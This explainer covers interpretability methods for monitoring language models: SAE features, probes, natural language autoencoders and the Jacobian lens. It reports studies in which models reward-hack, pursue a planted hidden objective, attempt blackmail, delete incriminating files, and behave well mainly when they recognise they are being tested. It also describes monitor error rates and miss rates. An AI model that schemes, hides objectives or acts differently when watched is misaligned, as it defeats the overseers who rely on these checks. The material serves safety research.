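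A better score can subtract the overlap, as a good SAE encoder does. If x_1 and x_2 are the values of the two neurons, the score ReLU(x_2 − 4/3 x_1) equals ReLU(f_2 − 4/3 f_1), so feature 3 no longer affects it. It correctly gives 0 on the original input and 0.5 on the weak activation that the threshold missed. However, feature 1 now lowers the score, so when feature 1 has a value of 2, feature 2 must exceed 2.67 before the score rises above zero. No linear score can remove both overlaps, because only the zero vector is perpendicular to both d_1 and d_3.

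The Arabic-script feature that Bricken and colleagues examined has the same trade-off. A threshold of 5 would make nearly every detection correct, but it would miss all the Arabic tokens on which the feature activates below 5.

### Long inputs

The pooling rule matters more as sessions get longer. Suppose each token of a harmless session has a 0.1% chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others. If the monitor takes the highest score, a session of n tokens triggers a false alarm with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 10% for 100 tokens and 63% for 1,000. Averaging can instead miss a feature that is active on only a few tokens. A feature with a value of 5 on ten tokens and zero on the other 990 has an average of only 0.05.

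Both problems appeared in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which tested probes on the activation vectors of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as detectors of requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained nearly all the probes on short prompts, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much, and then tested them on prompts padded with whole code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

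| Probe and pooling rule | Harmless long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 0.5% | 99.13% |
| Attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token | 0.0% | 87.88% |
| MultiMax probe with 20 heads, which adds up the highest value of each of 20 learned scores | 82.14% | 0.0% |
| Rolling attention probe, which takes the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens | 1.23% | 3.03% |

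Averaging over a whole prompt almost erased the signal from the attacks, while taking the maximum flagged most harmless prompts. The rolling average avoids both problems because a short harmful passage can fill its window, but a single stray token can't easily dominate it. Kramár and colleagues chose this probe for most of their further experiments. They set the thresholds on short prompts, and a different threshold would have changed both columns, so the table doesn't show which pooling rule is best for every purpose.

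### Base rates

Even a monitor with good error rates can produce mostly false alarms if bad sessions are rare. Press accounts of an October 2026 test by Goodfire, an interpretability company, describe a monitor that catches 94% of bad sessions and flags 8.7% of harmless ones. Suppose that one session in 1,000 is bad. Among 100,000 sessions, the monitor then gives these results:

- 100 sessions are bad, and it flags 94 of them.
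- 99,900 sessions are harmless, and it flags about 8,691 of them.

Only 94 of the 8,785 alarms are right, or about 1%. In general, if π is the share of sessions that are bad, T the true positive rate and F the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are right is

πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

The false positive rate would have to fall from 8.7% to about 0.09% for half of the alarms to be correct. The operators could instead use the monitor where bad sessions are common. If one session in ten is bad, as might happen in a test designed to provoke misbehaviour, about 55% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct.

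A high AUROC does not rule out this problem. A detector could score 1% of harmless sessions above every bad session and the other 99% below every bad session. Its AUROC would be 0.99, but any threshold low enough to catch a bad session would also flag at least 1% of the harmless ones. If one session in 1,000 is bad, at most about 9% of the detector's alarms would be correct.

Operators can therefore treat an alarm as a reason to run a second check that takes more compute, such as having a large language model read the whole conversation. In the example, the model would read 8,785 sessions instead of 100,000. If it flags 90% of the bad sessions it receives and 1% of the harmless ones, about 85 correct alarms and 87 false ones remain, so about half are correct. This calculation assumes that the two detectors' errors are unrelated. If the harmless sessions that trigger the monitor also tend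 to trigger the language model, more false alarms remain. The second check also cannot catch the six bad sessions that the monitor missed.

A cascade with two thresholds can recover some of the missed sessions. Kramár and colleagues accepted every prompt with a low probe score, flagged every prompt with a high score, and sent the rest to a language model. They chose thresholds by weighting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, and 25 times as heavily as false alarms on harmless questions about security. A cascade of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, but the uncertainty is large, and the error bars of most versions overlap. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* describes the same benefit for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++.

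### One feature, many features or raw activations

The score itself can come from decomposed features or directly from the activation vector. Researchers have compared three kinds of detector:

- A single-feature detector uses the value f_i of one SAE feature.
- A sparse SAE probe uses a weighted sum of the values of k features, with weights learned from labelled examples. Researchers often choose the k features whose average values differ most between positive and negative examples.
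- A raw-activation probe uses w·x + c, where the weights w and the constant c come from labelled examples.

The output of a raw-activation probe, like a logit, is a weighted sum of all the features, plus a constant and the reconstruction error's contribution, w·e. Feature i contributes f_i (w·d_i). A sparse SAE probe drops the error and all but k features. Dropping these parts should help the detector if they contain accidental patterns in the training examples, and harm it if they contain information about the target. Many researchers expected a benefit, particularly when labels are few or unreliable.

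In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this expectation on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, including recognising front-page headlines, ungrammatical sentences, spam and the sport an athlete plays. For the main results, they ran each text through Google's open model Gemma-2-9B and recorded the activation vector at the last token in one layer. They then trained SAE probes on 16 or 128 features from SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 or one million features. They compared these probes with five methods that used the raw activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

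They tested whether adding SAE probes to the other methods would improve results. For each task, they chose the method with the best AUROC on validation data and measured its AUROC on separate test data, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without. With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUROC. The SAE probes had scored better on the validation data than on the test data.

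That was the easy setting, in which the researchers expected no advantage for features. They also tested four harder ones:

- With scarce data, they used 20 training-set sizes from 2 to 1,024 examples.
- With unbalanced classes, positive examples made up between 5% and 95% of the data.
- With noisy labels, they flipped up to half of the training labels at random.
- With shifted data, they changed the test texts in eight tasks, for instance by translating them or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters.

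SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance at any amount of data, class balance or level of label noise. On shifted data, they often did worse than logistic regression. With noisy labels or shifted data, the validation data no longer resembled the test data and could not guide a fair choice of probe, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared logistic regression directly with one SAE probe.

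One of the shifted tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A feature described as "mentions of living rooms" reached an AUROC of 0.99 on English text, but only 0.64 when the researchers translated the test prompts into French. They then had a language model translate the phrase into 15 languages. The feature was more active on the English phrase than on any translation, and inactive on the French one. Its description was true but left out the restriction to English, which a person would discover only by testing the feature on texts other than the ones that suggested the description.

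Other descriptions were wrong. A feature labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors" separated places in Italy from other places with an AUROC of 0.989, so it evidently responded to Italian subjects. Another feature, for strings of numbers, identified headlines from Barack Obama's presidency with an AUROC of 0.782, probably because of an accident of the dataset. Someone who builds a monitor from a feature's description alone can miss the right feature or trust one that matches only by accident.

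Pooling explains part of an earlier disagreement about SAE probes. Anthropic researchers had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes in detecting dangerous biology questions, using each feature's highest value over the whole prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues pooled features this way on 60 of their datasets, SAE probes beat raw-activation probes on 19.6% of them, up from 2.2% without pooling. But the raw-activation probes used only the last token. When the researchers added attention probes, which also use all the tokens, SAE probes won on only 8.7% of datasets.

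Across eight SAE designs published up to December 2024, detection improved slightly with later designs, but the trend was not statistically significant. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes these results as substantially more negative than those the same researchers had posted a few months earlier.

### Detecting harmful intent

Most of these tasks were ordinary text classification. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published work on a safety task, which was to detect prompts in which a user asks for something harmful, whether or not the model complies. They used the nine-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2.

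The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a set of prompts for testing AI safety, with harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset. It also included jailbreaks, which are phrasings meant to make a model comply with a harmful request, and some harmful-looking text wrapped in harmless instructions, such as a request to count the words in the text. The shifted test data came from other sources and used different jailbreaks and harmless instructions, such as a request to repeat the text in capitals. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 shifted test examples.

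A linear probe on raw activations had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the shifted data. The best single features could not separate even the training examples well. SAE probes with about 20 features classified the familiar data almost perfectly but did clearly worse than the linear probe on the shifted data. The researchers had expected the opposite, because a probe restricted to a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

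They considered whether their SAEs were unsuitable for conversations because the original training data contained no replies written by the chat model. Further training on conversations closed only about half of the gap. They also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction x̂ instead of x, which removes the w·e term but keeps every feature. The loss was only about 0.002 on familiar test data, but on shifted data it was 0.048 with the original SAEs and 0.039 with the retrained ones. The reconstruction error therefore contained information about harmful intent that mattered mainly on shifted data.

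That finding is specific to SAEs, but the cause of the remaining gap is less clear. Smith and colleagues suggest several possibilities. What people label "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model. The SAE may have missed some relevant directions or learned them badly. The SAE may also represent accidental patterns just as cleanly as relevant ones, in which case using few features offers no protection against them.

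Marks, who was first author on *Sparse Feature Circuits*, objected that the experiment tests whether a classifier generalises better when it depends on a small set of concepts, not whether SAEs find the right concepts. He argued that even a perfect decomposition might not give sparse probes much of an advantage on new data. In a better test, he wrote, people would choose or exclude features by their meaning.

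Kantamneni and colleagues had tried a limited version of this with language models instead of people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described the eight most informative features for a task, and OpenAI's o1 ranked them by relevance so that the researchers could discard those that looked accidental. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052 in two tasks. This recovered little of the performance lost when the data changed, largely because the relevant features themselves stopped responding, as the "living room" feature did. Marks's objection is sound for perfect decompositions, but it does not show that current features are better detectors than these results suggest.

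Smith and colleagues cite similar results from Apollo Research, where linear probes outperformed SAE probes at detecting deception. After this and other disappointing results, they gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority but did not call SAEs useless. SAE features had helped them clean their own data. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts. Removing such accidental differences also kept the linear probe from learning them, so part of the probe's success may be due to the SAE.

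### Scarce labels and unknown categories

Kantamneni and colleagues found that features had no average benefit over probes, even with very few examples or badly corrupted labels, where Smith and colleagues had thought features might still have an advantage. The results on small training sets do not support the argument that these comparisons favour probes because probes need labelled examples of the right thing, which operators may not have.

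Operators with no labelled sessions can still use a feature as a monitor, although they cannot train a probe. The comparison with small training sets did not test this case, because it started at two examples. The operators would have to trust the feature's description and guess a threshold, and they could not estimate either error rate. They would not have discovered, for example, that a "living room" monitor does not respond to French.

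The evidence for using features is somewhat better when some labels are wrong. CoLA is a standard dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that a feature for ungrammatical text often didn't match the CoLA labels where those labels looked mistaken. They had three language models classify 1,000 sentences and took the majority answer as correct. By that standard, 25% of the original labels were wrong. On the wrongly labelled sentences, the single feature was more accurate than an SAE probe with 128 features, and that probe was considerably more accurate than logistic regression. One plausible reason is that SAE training never uses the labels, so a feature cannot learn the errors in them.

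Despite this advantage, the feature was about as accurate as logistic regression across all the sentences, so it must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones. Logistic regression also identified many of the labelling mistakes.

Marks makes a narrower claim, that features could help when operators know which property they want to isolate but have no examples that separate it from another. His example is SHIFT, which removed gender from the classifier of professors and nurses without gender labels. A conventional probe trained on the same biographies could not have told gender from profession. Marks acknowledges that deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well, so the task was easier than it had seemed. He still thinks features could help with this kind of problem, but another participant in the discussion doubted that it would arise often if people put as much effort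 into collecting data as into interpretability.

Nobody can collect examples of a problem they have not thought of, but features can suggest what to look for. Neel Nanda, a co-author of both negative studies, considers discovery the best use of SAEs. Once someone has identified a new category of problem, they can usually collect examples and train a probe on raw activations, in which case the monitor does not use the features that helped identify the problem.

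### Monitors in use

Google has deployed plain probes to monitor Gemini for cyberattack requests. The monitor draws on findings by Kramár and colleagues, who developed probes that read raw activations from a middle layer, without an SAE. When a score exceeds the threshold, the system can intervene.

On short prompts, their chosen probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary requests and 6.71% of harmless security questions, and it missed 8.58% of attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, when asked to judge the prompts, flagged 0.3% of the ordinary requests and 14.09% of the security questions, and it missed the same share of attacks. The probe missed 26.25% of conversations whose malicious aim emerges over several turns, while Flash missed 13.51%, but the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. If one short request in 1,000 were an attack and the rest were ordinary, about 12% of the probe's alarms would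 be correct, so even this monitor benefits from a second check. Neither probes nor language-model judges reliably catch people who deliberately try to avoid detection.

The Japanese company Rakuten uses a monitor to find personal data in text before the text reaches outside providers. According to the podcast Latent Space, the monitor marks individual tokens and works in English and Japanese. Rakuten could not train it on real customers' personal data, so the developers used synthetic examples and had to make the monitor work on real text. The podcast calls the method "interpretability-based", which could mean a probe on either SAE features or raw activations, so the deployment is not clear evidence for decomposed features. The same episode discusses why SAE features sometimes do worse than raw activations at detecting personal data, hallucinations and harmful intent.

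Goodfire's monitor is for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task as intended. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies this behaviour and describes Goodfire's detectors as probes. Probes can't establish the claim in the title. They can show that the activations contain information about cheating, but not that the model knows it is cheating.

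The 94% and 8.7% in the base-rate example come from an October 2026 test of the company's monitor on Kimi K3, an open-weight language model. That monitor reportedly builds on the same probes. Later press accounts give 93% and 5.5%. If one session in 1,000 is bad, about 1.7% of alarms would be correct with the later figures, instead of 1.1%. That share would be larger if reward hacking is more common, and it may be far more common on some tasks, particularly during training. The detection and false-alarm rates may also change outside a test, partly because some models can recognise when someone is evaluating them.

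Anthropic also uses probes as guardrails to flag possible trouble before an answer reaches the user, according to Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*. Goodfire has used probe readings as a reward during training, which makes the detector a way to change the model.

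## Finding features that nobody had asked about

Someone who builds a monitor has to decide beforehand what it should detect. In discovery, researchers instead look through a model's features, notice one that is unexpectedly active, and then work out what it means. An SAE makes this possible because, unlike a probe, it needs no labels, so it lists candidate features before anyone has decided what to look for. The list can have millions of entries, however, and most are unrelated to any problem in the model.

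### Comparing feature values

To shorten the list, researchers compare feature values in two situations. These may be two sets of prompts or, in what researchers call model diffing, the same prompts before and after some training. For each feature i they calculate

Δ_i = average of f_i after − average of f_i before

The researchers rank the features by Δ_i, read the texts on which the highest-ranked ones are most active, and describe what those texts have in common. They also steer the model with the best candidates to test whether these affect the behaviour in question, because training changes many features that don't.

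The ranking depends on what the researchers compare. Suppose that training a model on bad medical advice raises the average value of a medical vocabulary feature from 0.1 to 0.9 and that of a sarcasm feature from 0.1 to 0.4. The vocabulary feature ranks first, although it reflects only the subject of the training data. Now suppose that training on good medical advice raises the vocabulary feature just as much but leaves the sarcasm feature at 0.1. Subtracting the changes caused by good advice from those caused by bad advice gives 0 for vocabulary and 0.3 for sarcasm. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) uses a similar comparison to cancel out changes caused only by the subject matter.

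Averages also favour features that are active on many tokens. A feature that rises by 0.1 on every token has a Δ of 0.1, while one that rises by 10 on a single token in 1,000 has a Δ of only 0.01, even if that token determines what the model does.

Finally, someone has to choose features from the ranking. The 2026 study kept the 200 features that rose most and the 200 that fell most for each subject, then selected from these by hand. It gave priority to features whose descriptions mentioned jailbreaks, harmful content, manipulation or mockery, and to suppressed features for refusal or empathy. This is a sensible way to find more of what earlier studies had found, but it would miss an important feature whose description sounded harmless.

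### The hidden-objective exercise

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a model's hidden objective, which only the organisers knew. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how the model, a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku, acquired this objective. Its training data included invented documents about a University of Oxford study of reward models, the models that score answers during training. The fictional study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, from scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate to scoring answers lower if they recommend doctors. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and conceal why. The auditors had to find the common cause of these behaviours, which was that the model did whatever it had learned reward models would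 score highly.

Three of the four teams found the objective. Their methods included SAE features, adversarial prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only send prompts to the model, failed. This does not show how much the SAE helped, because the successful teams also had the training data.

Later tests with AI agents as auditors separated the two. In the first test, agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed with an SAE trained without those documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the first SAE may have worked mainly as an elaborate search tool for incriminating documents, and that SAEs may miss concepts that are rare in their training data or that a model infers by combining many documents.

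Their own test supports the second concern. They trained an SAE only on generic data and gave it to an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The SAE did not reliably improve the agent's success rate, whether or not the agent could also search the training data. It had features for individual biases, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias that connects them. When the agent could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents, it often searched for "reward model" and found them almost immediately.

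### The toxic persona feature

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used model diffing to look for the cause of a problem they had not planted. The problem was emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour learned in one subject spreads to unrelated ones. They trained versions of GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, on insecure code or on wrong answers in one of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a version trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

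To find the cause, they went through four steps:

1. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on activations from the model's middle layer.
2. They measured each feature's average value on 44 test prompts before and after the harmful training, and kept about 1,000 features that had risen sharply.
3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these, limited the strength so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent, and kept the ten features that caused the most misalignment.
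4. They described the ten by reading the texts that activated them most, partly by hand and partly with OpenAI's o3 model.

The feature with the strongest effect had ranked tenth by its rise in activity. None of the nine features ranked above it made the final ten, and one feature in the final ten had ranked 573rd, so reading only the top of the list would have been misleading. Dupre la Tour and Mossing later got better candidates when they ranked features by contribution.

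Wang and colleagues named the strongest feature "toxic persona". In ordinary text it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chats it responds to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Raising it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character. Lowering it in the misaligned versions suppressed their misalignment. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o had learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training data, and that training on bad advice strengthened the characters likely to give it. Some evidence for this comes from o3-mini, a different model that writes out its reasoning. After the researchers rewarded it for bad answers, its reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona".

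No single feature accounts for all of the misbehaviour, however. Raising the toxic persona feature led to more recommendations to break the law but no more factual errors, even though most of the misaligned versions had been trained on factual errors. Raising a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. Each trained version showed its own mixture of misbehaviour, and none matched the effect of any one feature.

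The toxic persona feature also became active before the standard test detected a problem. When 5% of the training examples contained malicious code or wrong health advice, the feature was already substantially more active, but the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health examples or 75% of the code examples were bad. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, which scored 0% on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive in other tests.

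This was early warning of a problem the researchers already understood. They had chosen the feature because it was active in models known to misbehave, on prompts known to provoke the misbehaviour. They then tried something closer to real discovery by dropping the test prompts and comparing feature values only on the training examples. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100, where someone reading the descriptions might have noticed them. But the researchers do not know how they would have picked out the features that mattered, because a steering test requires some idea of which behaviour to measure.

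Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the case was easy in other ways. The misbehaviour was frequent, another model could grade it, and the training was brief and narrow, so the feature responsible was likely to be among those that changed most. The SAE also still worked on the altered models. They suggest that researchers may need a crosscoder after longer training. A crosscoder is a relative of the SAE that learns one set of features from several layers or models.

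### Features for fake and fictional content

As its training progressed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked more and more often during safety tests that it was being tested, and it rarely misbehaved when it said this. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, the test may underestimate how badly it would behave in use. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the model, could not rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception.

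A model might also recognise a test without mentioning it, so Anthropic looked for evidence in the activations. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety and performance report released with the model in 2025, describes the investigation. The researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of a version from late in training, checked that it reconstructed the activations of other versions about equally well, and used it to compare an early version with the final one. On tests designed to tempt the model into misconduct, several of the ten features whose activity increased most were related to artificial content. Anthropic singled out four, labelled "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety".

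In one set of tests the researchers measured the features only on the prompts, so the rise there could not have come from the model's own remarks about being tested. The same rankings also contained features for colons in data files, fragments of words and polite requests. The researchers chose four features by judging which changes were relevant.

The researchers then suppressed these four features, six others with related labels, and four steering vectors made from contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They suppressed each one separately, at every token.

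| Test | Unaltered model mentioned a test | Misconduct, unaltered | Misconduct under suppression | Misconduct by the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 artificial temptations | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the vector | about 11% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | at most a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

On the first test, suppressing any of the vectors made the model mention being tested less often, but only some led to misconduct. In one scenario, the model played a company's AI assistant that had been improperly sharing the company's techniques with students, and it could delete the incriminating files. It normally refused, but with one of the contrast vectors suppressed, it did its routine work and then deleted them. The unaltered model had not mentioned a test in this scenario, so Anthropic takes the change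 as suggestive evidence that the model had recognized the test without saying so, and that this had affected its original answer.

As a control, the researchers suppressed ten randomly chosen SAE features at the same strength. This caused a smaller drop in remarks about testing and no misconduct, so a disturbance of that strength does not always produce the original results. But ten features is a small sample, and if suppressing one feature in ten could cause misconduct, a random draw of ten would miss all such features about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Most randomly chosen features are also probably inactive on these prompts, so suppressing them removes nothing the model was using. A stricter control would use unrelated features that are equally active on the same prompts, as Liu and Deng did in their ablations.

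Even with a perfect control, the cause could be something other than evaluation awareness. The feature for fake or suspicious content responds to false statements and promotes the word "fraud". Suppressing it might make a model less wary in general, and so easier to lead into wrongdoing whether or not it recognises a test. In one longer test with this feature suppressed, the model used personal data marked "Do Not Use" while stating that doing so broke the rules. Anthropic acknowledges that its vectors might mix evaluation awareness with ethical behaviour and that suppression might weaken the model's reasoning.

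The researchers also checked whether the four features predicted behaviour when nobody altered the model. They took 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model, because the final version mentioned testing too often for a useful comparison. Among responses that did not mention a test, the features distinguished misconduct from good conduct only slightly better than chance. The features may contribute to the model's good behaviour, but they explain little of the variation between responses.

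Evaluation awareness also affected what Anthropic reported about later models. According to a passage from the Claude Haiku 4.5 card quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic withheld the full results of a test suite on blackmail, murder and framing someone for financial crimes because the model so often recognised the tests. By 2026, Anthropic was also using such features to search training records. According to *Section 4b*, an unofficial restatement of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, an automated system sampled these records, flagged those in which features for concepts such as deception or evaluation awareness reached the 99th percentile, then grouped the flagged records and filtered them for worrying behaviour. A percentile threshold always flags some records, even if the model is harmless, so only the later steps could show whether there was a problem.

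Nobody can check directly whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised a given test, but researchers can study models for which the answer is known. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a project that trained models to act differently under evaluation.

### Natural language autoencoders

The four features that Anthropic singled out could only indicate evaluation awareness in rough terms such as "fictional content". A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, produces sentences instead. It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. One receives the activation vector x from a single token and writes a short text z. The other receives only that text and tries to rebuild the vector. Training minimises

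‖x − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the rebuilt vector. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations, so like SAEs they leave a considerable error.

The formula does not require the text to be true or even readable. The text is readable because the researchers first trained the NLA on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. The NLA therefore describes thoughts partly because it was trained to, and the fact that it does so is not in itself evidence that the model has such thoughts.

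The texts also contain false claims, for example about sentences that are not in the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a passage's general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and that claims repeated at several tokens were more likely to be true. They could establish this only for claims about the input, which anyone can check, not for claims about the model's reasoning.

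For evaluation awareness, they therefore checked whether the readings changed when they should. They read 50 random tokens from each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses and counted a response as aware if any of the 50 resulting texts referred to a test.

- **Tests and real use:** The NLA flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model had never mentioned being tested. In real coding sessions it flagged 2 of 50, and both turned out to be conversations about designing evaluations.
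- **Steering:** Steering towards evaluation awareness raised the share of flagged responses on all six evaluations that the researchers tried, and steering away lowered it.
- **Realistic prompts:** When the researchers had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like ordinary requests, the share fell or stayed the same on every one, although several of the differences were within the margin of error.

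These checks support comparisons between conditions but not the absolute figures, because reading more tokens would raise the share of flagged responses. On a blackmail test, more responses openly mentioned a test than the NLA flagged, because the 50 tokens it read often missed the relevant passage.

The NLA's most convincing discovery concerned an unrelated fault in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's texts referred to the user as a native Russian speaker long before the model wrote any Russian. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, and they found some that paired a prompt translated into English with an answer still in the original language. Nobody had thought to ask whether the model represented the user as Russian, and the faulty examples independently confirmed what the NLA's texts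 had suggested.

On the hidden-objective model, agents without access to the training data could find the common cause with an NLA but not with the SAE. The NLA had some advantage because it started as a copy of that model, so its weights already contained information from the invented documents, while the SAE had seen only generic data. The choice of layer also mattered, since an NLA trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation vector it reads, which takes too much computation for researchers to run it on every token of a long record.

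### The Jacobian lens and the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe a cheaper method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens. It reads an activation vector as a list of words that the vector makes the model more likely to write, now or later. To construct it, the researchers measure how slight changes in one layer's activation vector affect the final layer at the same token and all later ones, and average these slopes over 1,000 texts. The result is a matrix J for each layer. With W as the matrix that turns the final layer's vector into logits, the score of every word in the vocabulary is, apart from a rescaling step,

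W J x

Averaging separates what a vector tends to make the model say from its effect in one particular text. Each word has its own direction, so nobody has to write labels, but the method can only name concepts that correspond to a single token. The J-space is the set of vectors that combine a small number of these directions, typically up to 25. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variance in the activations.

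To check the readings, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the J-lens showed "Soccer". When they swapped the directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time. They then split a separately measured vector for each concept into a part inside the J-space and a much larger remainder. Swapping the part inside the J-space succeeded 59% of the time, and swapping the remainder succeeded 5% of the time. This is good evidence that the J-lens shows what the model is ready to report. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

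Gurnee and colleagues also used the J-lens on a blackmail test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 learns that an executive who is having an affair plans to shut it down. Before the model wrote anything, the readings included "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers removed the directions for about thirty words like "fake" and "fictional" and sampled 30 responses to each of six prompts. The share of responses that mentioned a test fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 of 180, or 7%. In most responses the model still refused on ethical grounds. These results agree with the earlier ones from SAE features, although the two methods select directions differently.

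In the hidden-objective model, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words even for prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?", but they never did in a comparison model without the objective. However, the researchers knew which two words to look for. An auditor who didn't would have had to pick them out from ordinary entries such as "chat" and "assistant", so this is better evidence for detection than for discovery. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that a well-practised misbehaviour might not pass through the J-space.

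### From a label to a claim about the model

A feature labelled "fictional content" can be active without the model taking its situation to be fictional, because the label may be wrong. Language models wrote most of the labels for Claude Sonnet 4.5's features, based on texts that activate each feature strongly and the words it promotes. This evidence does little to explain why a feature is moderately active on a very different text. In the test on financial crimes, the feature that rose most was labelled "sexual/NSFW roleplay", which a person had written to replace the automatic label. The model is unlikely to have taken financial crime for sexual roleplay. The feature probably responds to something broader, such as invented scenes in general, and the label describes only its most striking examples. The label "fake or suspicious content" could be misleading in the same way.

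An accurate feature label can describe the text without describing how the model represents its own situation. Many of the test prompts were machine-generated, so a feature for machine-generated text should be active on them. But a model could represent a prompt as artificial without representing it as a test. Showing that it does both requires other evidence, such as the drop in remarks about testing when researchers suppress the feature. That evidence is missing when there is no behaviour to compare with the feature's activity.

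Drawing conclusions is harder still when no suspicious feature turns up. Anthropic found no features for deception or secrecy among those that changed during Claude Sonnet 4.5's training, but warned that this does not rule out strategic deception. The hidden-objective model, for example, had learned about reward-model bias and acted on it, yet an SAE trained on generic data had no clear feature for that bias. A search can also miss a feature that is in another layer, is active on too few tokens to affect the average, or has a harmless-sounding label.

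An empty result is more reassuring if the search usually detects problems that exist. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is strategically deceptive. If the search would detect half of such models and never raises a false alarm, an empty result lowers the chance to about 5%. If it would detect only one in ten, the chance falls only to about 9%. Researchers can estimate the detection rate only by running the search on models with known hidden problems, and the SAE trained on generic data did not reliably help with the one such model described here.

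## Changing a feature's value

Anthropic suppressed features for fake and fictional content in Claude Sonnet 4.5 to test an explanation of the model's behaviour. Researchers also use steering to control behaviour, and they have begun to use features and other directions in activation space during training so that the change lasts.

### Adding, clamping and ablating

There are three basic operations on a feature i. With x as the original activation vector and x′ as the altered one, they are:

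- **Adding:** x′ = x + α d_i, where α is a fixed strength
- **Clamping:** x′ = x + (c − f_i) d_i, which sets the feature to the value c
- **Ablating:** x′ = x − f_i d_i, which is clamping with c = 0

Adding and clamping differ when the feature's value varies between inputs. In the toy example, feature 3 has a value of 1, so adding 3 and clamping at 4 give the same result. On an input where the feature is off, adding gives 3 and clamping gives 4. If the feature is at 6, adding raises it to 9, while clamping lowers it to 4.

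Clamping feature 3 at 4 on the original input gives

x′ = (2.6, 0.8) + (4 − 1) × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.4, 3.2)

The logit, with weights u = (0.5, −1), falls from 0.5 to −1.0, because each of the three extra units lowers it by 0.5. The projection of the activation vector on d_2 rises from 0.8 to 3.2, even though feature 2 is still absent. A monitor that applies a threshold of 1.6 to this projection now raises a false alarm. Later layers also compute weighted sums of activations, so any part of the model that responds to feature 2 may react to the change.

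Some researchers remove a whole direction instead of a feature value. If d_i has length one, this directional ablation is

x′ = x − (x·d_i) d_i

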